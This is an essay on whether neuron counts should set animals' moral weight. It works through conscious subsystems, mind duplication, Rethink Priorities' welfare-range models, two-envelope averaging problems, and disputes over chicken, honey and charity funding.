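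Even a low probability that both premises are true can substantially raise the expected number of subjects in a human. Suppose there is one subsystem for every 220 million neurons, which gives a chicken one and a human about 390. If each premise has a probability of 0.2, the probability that both are true is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Otherwise, the human has one subject. The expected number in a human is then 0.04 × 390 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17, compared with one in a chicken.

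Subsystems could also be much smaller, since some adult insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. A human brain would divide into 8.6 million parts of that size and a chicken's into 22,000. The calculation now needs a third probability, that parts this small are conscious. If all three are 0.2, they multiply to 0.008:

- Human: 0.008 × 8,600,000 + 0.992 × 1 ≈ 68,801 subjects
- Chicken: 0.008 × 22,000 + 0.992 × 1 ≈ 177 subjects

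The ratio is about 389 to 1, almost the same as the ratio of neurons. Greater scepticism changes it little, because the unlikely case contains so many subjects that it still accounts for most of the expected total. If the three probabilities are only 0.05 each, a human has about 1,076 expected subjects and a chicken just under four, a ratio of about 287 to 1.

These figures apply to welfare only if the subsystems have good and bad feelings, because to a hedonist a part of the brain that merely sees colours doesn't matter. The subsystems' feelings must also follow those of the whole animal, and Tomasik gives a reason in *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* to expect only a partial match. He imagines a human brain as a million insect-sized parts, 100,000 of which are suffering at any moment. A punch in the face raises that number to 200,000. Preventing the punch would therefore spare 100,000 parts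 from suffering, and counting all million would overstate the good it does.

It is also unclear how to divide up a brain. Fischer and colleagues assume that subsystems don't overlap, but the two premises don't require this. In *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, the philosopher Brian Cutter points out that if the mind is purely physical, a brain minus one neuron seems to be conscious too. Since any neuron could be the missing one, each person would contain billions of nearly identical subjects. Cutter concludes that the mind is not purely physical. A less drastic response is to deny that a system that would be conscious on its own must also be conscious inside a larger brain.

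Fischer and colleagues mainly criticize the claim that parts of a brain would be conscious on their own. They argue that many theories of consciousness describe brain activity that accompanies people's reports of experience, without explaining what consciousness is. Such theories give no reason to think that the same activity is conscious in something that can't report anything. Some theorists do claim to explain consciousness itself, but their claims are far more speculative.

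Functionalism doesn't much support using neuron counts either. A fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons, and a human brain has more than 400,000 times as many. But the fly's neurons evolved to run a whole fly, while a group of 200,000 human neurons evolved to make a small contribution to running a human, so the two probably do different things. Attention and some other functions that consciousness may require might occur only once, or a few times, in each brain. The extra human neurons more plausibly sharpen perception or combine more information. This is a strong objection for functionalists, but an identity theorist might care less whether the functions match.

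The authors also doubt that conscious subsystems would justify prioritizing people over animals in practice. Chickens would have subsystems too, and the authors consider a human-to-chicken ratio below 400 too small to cancel the advantage they see in the best animal charities. A theory permissive enough to count parts of a human brain as conscious would probably count tiny animals as conscious as well. The average human body carries 1.5 to 2.5 million mites, which together have about 1% as many neurons as a human brain, and some 20 quadrillion ants are alive today. Anyone who takes small chances of consciousness seriously should therefore spend far more on studying small invertebrates, and might have to prioritize them over people.

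Rethink Priorities recommends not acting on the idea of conscious subsystems for now. The probabilities are low and a new argument could change them. Someone could equally propose that small brains feel the most intense pain because they can't soften it. Until there is evidence, Rethink Priorities would treat different types of brain roughly alike, or devote only a limited share of resources to the possibility of subsystems. This caution is sensible, but it isn't neutral between humans and animals, because treating brains alike gives a chicken much more weight than its neuron count would.

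### One mind on a thousand servers

Exact copies of a mind pose a harder problem for Shriver than parts of a brain do. A reader of Rethink Priorities' shorter version imagined an interviewer who is leaving a room with two robots and must decide whether to switch off the light. One robot likes the light and runs on a single server. The other prefers the dark and runs on 1,000 servers, which all do the same computation and vote on the result to prevent errors. The second robot doesn't know it runs on 1,000 servers, and it reports no stronger feelings than it would on one. The reader would switch off the light, reasoning that it is as if 1,000 robots wanted the dark.

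In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) gives reasons to agree. If two identical brains share a single experience, then copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain. Torturing someone would also add none if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere, so on this view nobody could ever cause any pain. Bostrom concludes that two identical brains have two experiences.

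This undermines Shriver's reply about the chain of five neurons, which assumes that extra parts add no experience unless they change what the system does. The robot on 1,000 servers behaves as it would on one, yet it may contain 1,000 times as much experience. No test of its behaviour could reveal the difference, so the lack of a test isn't a decisive objection to the relay chain example either. Functionalists can accept this, because each server carries out the complete function of a mind, so they can count 1,000 minds of the same kind. They only have to give up the idea that the same inputs and outputs guarantee the same amount of experience.

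However, Bostrom thinks that duplicating a section of a computer that runs a conscious mind adds experience only if the duplicate is insulated from the original and could be conscious alone. He imagines slicing the computer lengthwise by putting insulation through the middle of every wire and component. This produces two minds, because each half could carry on by itself if the other received different inputs. But if an engineer doubles each component separately and lets the two signals merge before they reach the next component, there is still only one mind, because a single component is far too simple to be conscious.

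The 1,000 servers pass this test if each runs the whole mind and they vote only on the final output. Shriver's five relay neurons fail it. A brain that used two neurons for every job but merged their signals at each step would also fail it. So the server example refutes a premise of Shriver's reply, but it doesn't show that the longer chain has more moral weight.

The duplication argument supports using neuron counts only if larger brains contain more circuits that are both independent and capable of consciousness. The parts of a human brain are specialised and constantly exchange signals, so it is not equivalent to 390 chicken brains side by side. However, Bostrom argues that partly separated or unreliable components could produce a fractional amount of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind. A large brain with loosely connected parts might therefore have somewhat more than one mind's worth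 of experience, but nobody knows how to calculate that amount from its neuron count.

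## How neuron counts were used and disputed afterwards

Shriver recommended neuron counts as one input among several but did not say how much weight to give them. His colleagues had to choose a weight in early 2023, when Rethink Priorities published its welfare ranges.

### A one-ninth share

Those estimates rest mainly on a review of research into more than 90 traits, such as parental care and anxiety-like behaviour, in 11 farmed species. In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Laura Duffy describes how the team turned traits into numbers. If reviewers judged that a species likely has a trait, a program picks a probability between 0.75 and 1, then assigns the trait to the animal with that probability. Traits that nobody has studied count as absent. The program adds up the animal's traits, giving five times the weight to those the team was most confident about, and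 divides the total by the human total, which assumes that humans have every trait. It does this 10,000 times for each species to produce a spread of estimates.

Duffy ran eight models of this kind, which differ in the traits they include and the formula they apply to the total. One model cubes the total. She multiplied the results by the probability that the animal is sentient, and allowed a 28% chance that animals whose eyes can follow a faster flicker also experience more per second. She then combined the eight in a mixture model, which weights each model by its probability of being right. A second version adds a ninth model, in which an animal's welfare range is its neuron count divided by a human's, and weights all nine equally.

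| Animal | Neuron count alone | Mean without neurons | Mean with neurons | Median without neurons | Median with neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.0054 | 0.548 | 0.484 | 0.565 | 0.512 |
| Chicken | 0.0024 | 0.368 | 0.326 | 0.368 | 0.327 |
| Carp | 0.00016 | 0.199 | 0.175 | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| Bee | 0.0000013 | 0.165 | 0.148 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Shrimp | 0.000001 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

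The bee's neuron figure implies about 110,000 neurons, but a honeybee has about a million, so the figure looks about nine times too low. Correcting it would not visibly change the averages, because both the original and corrected figures are practically zero compared with the others.

Including neuron counts lowers the means by roughly a ninth. The medians of small animals fall further, by 36% for shrimp, because putting a ninth of the weight at the bottom of the scale moves the median to what was the 44th percentile. The low end changes most, with a chicken's 5th percentile dropping from 0.086 to 0.002, which is the neuron count figure. Any model that has more than 5% of the weight and gives lower numbers than all the others will set the 5th percentile alone. So the very low end of the published range for chickens comes from the decision to include neuron counts, not from the research on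 chickens' traits.

Rethink Priorities published the version with neuron counts, giving medians of 0.332 for chickens and 0.515 for pigs. When a reader asked why, Duffy answered that the team was sceptical of neuron counts but that many people in effective altruism put real credence in them, and that the choice made little difference. Rethink Priorities calls the one-ninth weight it gave neuron counts "a kind of compromise with community credences". Shriver's arguments do not imply this or any other specific weight.

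The project's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), uses three models. A "neurophysiological model", which draws on features of the nervous system, including neuron counts, gets 30% of the weight. An equality model, which gives every sentient animal the same welfare range, gets 10%, and a simple count of traits gets 60%. Bob Fischer, who edited the book, later said that the neurophysiological measures imply implausibly large differences between species, and that the team gave them considerable weight largely out of respect for people who trust them.

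### Averages and units

Even a much larger weight on the neuron count model would have changed the chicken's mean less than one might expect, because a model that produces tiny numbers can do little to an average except reduce the weight on the others. If the neuron count model has weight *w*, the mean is *w* × 0.0024 + (1 − *w*) × 0.368. *w* has to be about 0.91 to cut the mean to a tenth of 0.368. Someone who gives neuron counts a 50% chance of being right still gets a mean of 0.185, about 76 times the figure from neuron counts alone.

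The result depends on the unit, however. Take single values for simplicity, instead of Duffy's full distributions. The eight trait models make a chicken worth 0.368 of a human, and neuron counts make it worth 0.0024. Averaging them with weights of 8/9 and 1/9 gives about 0.33. But the same two opinions can be stated as chickens per human, 2.7 and 410:

- Humans per chicken: 8/9 × 0.368 + 1/9 × 0.0024 ≈ 0.33
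- Chickens per human: 8/9 × 2.7 + 1/9 × 410 ≈ 48, so a chicken is worth about 0.02 of a human

Both lines use the same evidence and weights, but their answers differ by a factor of about 16. Philosophers call this a two-envelope problem, after a puzzle in which a similar average makes it seem better to swap your sealed envelope for the other, whichever one you hold.

There is a reasonable case for the first line. People know human pain from their own lives and define suffering by reference to it. They are uncertain about the chicken, so the human should be the fixed unit and the chicken's value should vary from model to model. Michael St. Jules has defended a version of this view. It works well if the models disagree only about what happens in a chicken, but less well if they also disagree about humans. For example, if large brains contain conscious subsystems in only some models, a human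 has more experience in those models than in the others.

St. Jules acknowledges the difficulty by imagining several standards for what makes a being's welfare matter. Chickens certainly meet some of them, which together hold 80% of our credence, and certainly fail the rest. A chicken's expected weight could still be anywhere from almost nothing to almost that of a human, depending on how much each standard is worth relative to the others, and he doubts that anyone can justify a particular rate for converting between them. Rethink Priorities' averages all use the human unit, and its finding that neuron counts barely matter depends on that choice as much as on the one-ninth weight.

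### Animal charities against human charities

The welfare ranges soon became part of a dispute about charitable funding. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that had given Rethink Priorities $315,500 for the research, was spending an average of 17% of its "neartermist" money (money for causes other than the long-term future) on animals. In *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, Ariel Simnegar (2023) argued that on Rethink Priorities' weights, campaigns to free hens from cages had done about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the best charities for people.

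A commenter called Hamish McDoodles preferred cortical neuron counts and tried to show that they reversed the result. He used an estimate that past campaigns had helped hens for 41 chicken-years per dollar, and assumed that a cage halves a hen's welfare, a number he admitted to making up. If a chicken counts as 0.332 of a human, a dollar buys 41 × 0.5 × 0.332, or about 6.8 healthy human years. The best human charities buy about 0.01, so the hen campaigns do better by roughly 680 to 1. With Shriver's neuron-count ratio of 1/390, they still do better by about 5 to 1. McDoodles first calculated that neuron counts would put human charities slightly ahead, because he had made an arithmetic error. In a follow-up, *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* (2024), Simnegar quoted McDoodles's concession that animal charities stay "an order of magnitude ahead" even on neuron counts.

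Older figures support the same conclusion. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, estimated that hen campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as top charities if a year of a chicken's life counted as much as a year of a human's. If that estimate is divided by 390, the campaigns still do about 26 times as much good per dollar.

But a lead of 5 to 1 is far less secure than a lead of 680 to 1. Simnegar allowed that further campaigns might be ten times less effective than past ones, since campaigners may have already won the easiest victories. Hens would then still lead by 68 to 1 on Rethink Priorities' weights, but would trail by about 2 to 1 on neuron counts. Using neuron counts could therefore change whether a donor should prefer hens, provided the donor relies on them alone.

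Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied that the foundation had tried to equalise returns within each area and had not focused on direct comparisons between farm animals and people. Fischer told McDoodles that he regretted leading with point estimates, which he called placeholders, and would rather have led with the broader conclusion that the welfare ranges of farmed vertebrates are probably within a factor of ten of a human's. A tenth of a human's welfare range is 39 times the estimate for a chicken based on neuron counts.

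The argument resumed in October 2024, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on animal welfare and global health. In *What are the strongest arguments for the side you voted against*, a discussion from that week, Will Howard wrote that he leaned towards neuron counts, and even more towards extreme uncertainty. He therefore put animal charities about ten times ahead of global health charities, while others claimed 1,000 or a million times.

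A critic who ran a charity that helps people published the most detailed objection of the week. He thought four decisions had pushed the project's results in animals' favour: the choice of researchers, the assumption of hedonism, the small role of neuron counts, and the failure to discount animal behaviour that resembles human behaviour. He pointed out that a pig has about 1/200 as many neurons as a human but a median welfare range half as large. He did not think the project had meaningfully followed Shriver's advice on neuron counts, and he guessed that their small role alone had raised the animals' numbers by a factor of between 5 and 100.

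Fischer replied that the critic had shown that the decisions favoured animals, but not that they were wrong. He named three things that could cast doubt on the main result: a reason to think that another team would find that chickens feel pain much less intensely than humans, a reason to think that neuron counts track how intense pain can be, or a principled way to discount evidence from behaviour. He added that the team could emphasise neuron counts much more without greatly changing the results. Even a 20% chance that animals have no welfare range would lower the estimates by only 20%. He also listed decisions that had gone against animals, such as treating unstudied traits as absent and giving no credit for senses that humans lack.

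Fischer's arithmetic is right as long as the human unit is fixed. Cutting the chicken's mean fivefold would require giving neuron counts a weight of about 81%, and cutting it a hundredfold would require 99.7%. Adopting the critic's guess would therefore mean nearly replacing the project's method.

Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on these estimates, thought the weights given to the different models were close to arbitrary. He observed that people who can't judge between models rarely give any of them much less than an equal share. If seven-year-olds were asked whether gravity weakens with distance to the power of −2, −20 or −200, and their votes split 60%, 20% and 20%, the average answer would be −45.2. That is absurd, because the children's votes carry no information about gravity. Grilo's objection applies equally to the one-ninth weight for neuron counts and the eight-ninths given to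 counting traits.

### The honey dispute

Bees are a harder test of both methods than chickens are. In *Don't Eat Honey* (2025), Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argued that honey is worse than any other common animal product. By his figures, a kilogram of honey requires over 200,000 days of bee life, while a kilogram of chicken requires 23 days of chicken life. He used Rethink Priorities' estimates that bees suffer about 7% as intensely as humans at the median and 15% at the mean. He concluded that a kilogram of honey is over 500 times worse than a kilogram of chicken, even if a bee's life is only a tenth as unpleasant as a chicken's.

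Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied there that nobody who had thought about it reasonably could believe the 15%. He told Adelstein to "at the very least use some kind of neuron basis". Habryka considered neuron counts a much better basis than Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, though still not a great one, and he also rejected the hedonism behind the exercise. He later said he objected most to Adelstein taking the project's result at face value, without caveats. He also complained that the project relied almost entirely on behaviour and ignored how brains work. He said characters in modern video games would pass many of the same behavioural tests, even though they obviously aren't conscious.

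This is a good objection to a checklist of traits, and Rethink Priorities concedes that scoring traits as present or absent is coarse. But it gives less support to neuron counts, which face a similar counterexample. Years earlier, a commenter on a blog post by Carl Shulman had imagined a laboratory growing an enormous brain whose neurons are connected at random, with nothing resembling consciousness. Tomasik accepted the example but thought that neuron counts might still be a crude approximation among typical animals, whose brains evolution has organised. A defender of behavioural traits can similarly argue that the traits are a crude guide among farmed animals, even if they fail for video game characters.

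Replacing the welfare ranges with neuron counts also changes Adelstein's conclusion less than readers might expect from the tone of the argument. A chicken has about 220 times as many neurons as a bee, but on his other assumptions a kilogram of honey would still be about four times as bad as a kilogram of chicken. Few people eat even a quarter as much honey as chicken, however, so chicken would be the worse part of most diets. His other assumptions are weak too. One commenter found no evidence in the essay that a bee's ordinary day is a tenth as bad as a broiler chicken's, and a beekeeper disputed the figure of 200,000 days.

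One participant in the thread, who thought it plausible that bee suffering is comparable to human suffering, would still have guessed a weight of about 1%. He warned that simply averaging the views runs into the two-envelope problem. In a related exchange, a defender of high weights for insects argued that a model giving a tiny ratio should hardly affect the expected value, because most of that value comes from the cases where the model is wrong. For example, a 1% chance that a bee counts for a tenth of a human adds 0.001 to its expected weight, about 90 times the weight its neuron count implies. The argument is sound if a human's weight is the fixed unit. If one instead averages the number of bees equal to one human, a small chance that neuron counts are right can dominate the result.

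### Neuron counts raised to a power

Grilo found that one formula comes close to the estimates in Fischer's book. It divides an animal's neuron count by a human's and raises the result to the power 0.188. At that power, an animal needs about 40 times as many neurons to count twice as much. The table shows the results of using different powers for a chicken, which has 1/390 of a human's neurons, and a shrimp, which has about a millionth.

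| Power | Chicken relative to a human | Shrimp relative to a human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.188 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 (Tomasik's suggestion) | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 1 (proportional) | 0.0026 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.0000066 | 0.000000000001 |

Grilo thinks any power from 0 to 2 is a reasonable best guess. The book's tentative figure for shrimp is 0.08, close to the 0.07 his formula gives.

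David Moss replied that the fit has the same weakness as the correlations in his 2023 survey write-up with Willem Sleegers, *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count*, because almost any measure of size will fit a few very different species. Grilo agreed, explaining that if welfare ranges follow a power of neuron count, and neuron count follows a power of brain mass, then welfare ranges also follow a power of brain mass. He concluded that the choice between neurons and another measure of size matters much less than the choice of exponent. Another writer suggested that the fit arises because most of the book's weight goes to a count of mental abilities, and animals may need more neurons to have more of these abilities.

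Shulman had compared scaling rules in 2015, after MacAskill answered an online question about whether to save one horse-sized duck or a hundred duck-sized horses. MacAskill chose the horses, and said his best guess was to weight animals by the logarithm of their neural mass. He soon realised that this suited his intuitions badly for insects. Shulman worked out the consequences with 100,000 neurons for an insect and 200 million for a chicken. One chicken then equals 2,000 insects if weight is proportional to neurons, 45 if it follows the square root, and 1.7 if it follows the logarithm. (For a cow with 3 billion neurons, his table gives 4.48 insects under the logarithm, but his own figures make it 1.9.)

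Farming probably affects hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for each farmed land animal. Shulman concluded that wild insects would outweigh the farmed animals under all three rules, even after discounting insects for the chance that they feel nothing. People who had proposed the gentler rules usually wanted to give cows somewhat more weight than chickens, and few of them had intended ants to matter most. Rethink Priorities similarly warns that some ways of using neuron counts would raise its figures for invertebrates. If moral weight were proportional to the logarithm of neuron count, a bee with a million neurons would count for more than half as much as a human.

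Grilo has since applied power laws to the total welfare of whole animal populations, including the tiny animals in soil. One well-studied species of microscopic worm, a nematode, has 302 neurons. One chicken equals about 730,000 of these worms if welfare is proportional to neuron count, but 13 if it is proportional to neuron count raised to the power of 0.188. He extended the method to trees and bacteria by using their energy consumption in place of neurons. He had recommended research into improving the lives of soil animals, but he grew more pessimistic about it and now thinks it is better to research how the welfare of different organisms compares.

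### A figure for any species

Neuron counts are appealing largely because economists who assess public policies may need a weight for almost any species. The economist Romain Espinosa, for example, has weighted animals by the number of neurons in the cortex, or in its counterpart in birds. The encephalisation quotient, which corrects brain size for body size, is nearly as convenient because analysts can in principle calculate it even for species with no published value. Fischer suggested it as the best bet for a single proxy.

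Used as a strict multiplier, however, it would also produce strange weights, with one human equal to about six elephants or six squirrels. Nobody has shown that it tracks the intensity of animals' feelings any better than neuron counts do. An analyst who wants a formula for every species would do better to follow Grilo's advice and report results for several powers of the neuron count, so that readers can see whether the decision changes.

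Using neuron counts instead of a higher welfare range may not change some decisions. Shriver noted that even neuron counts improve on giving animals no weight. In an example from Rethink Priorities, a caged hen is halfway from neutral to the worst life it could have, and a cage-free system brings it back to a quarter of the way. For a million hens over one year, that gain equals 83,000 years of healthy human life at a welfare range of 0.332, and 640 years at the neuron-count figure of 1/390. If a government values a healthy year at $100,000, even the neuron count would justify spending up to $64 per hen per year, or about 20 cents an egg for a hen that lays roughly 300 eggs a year.
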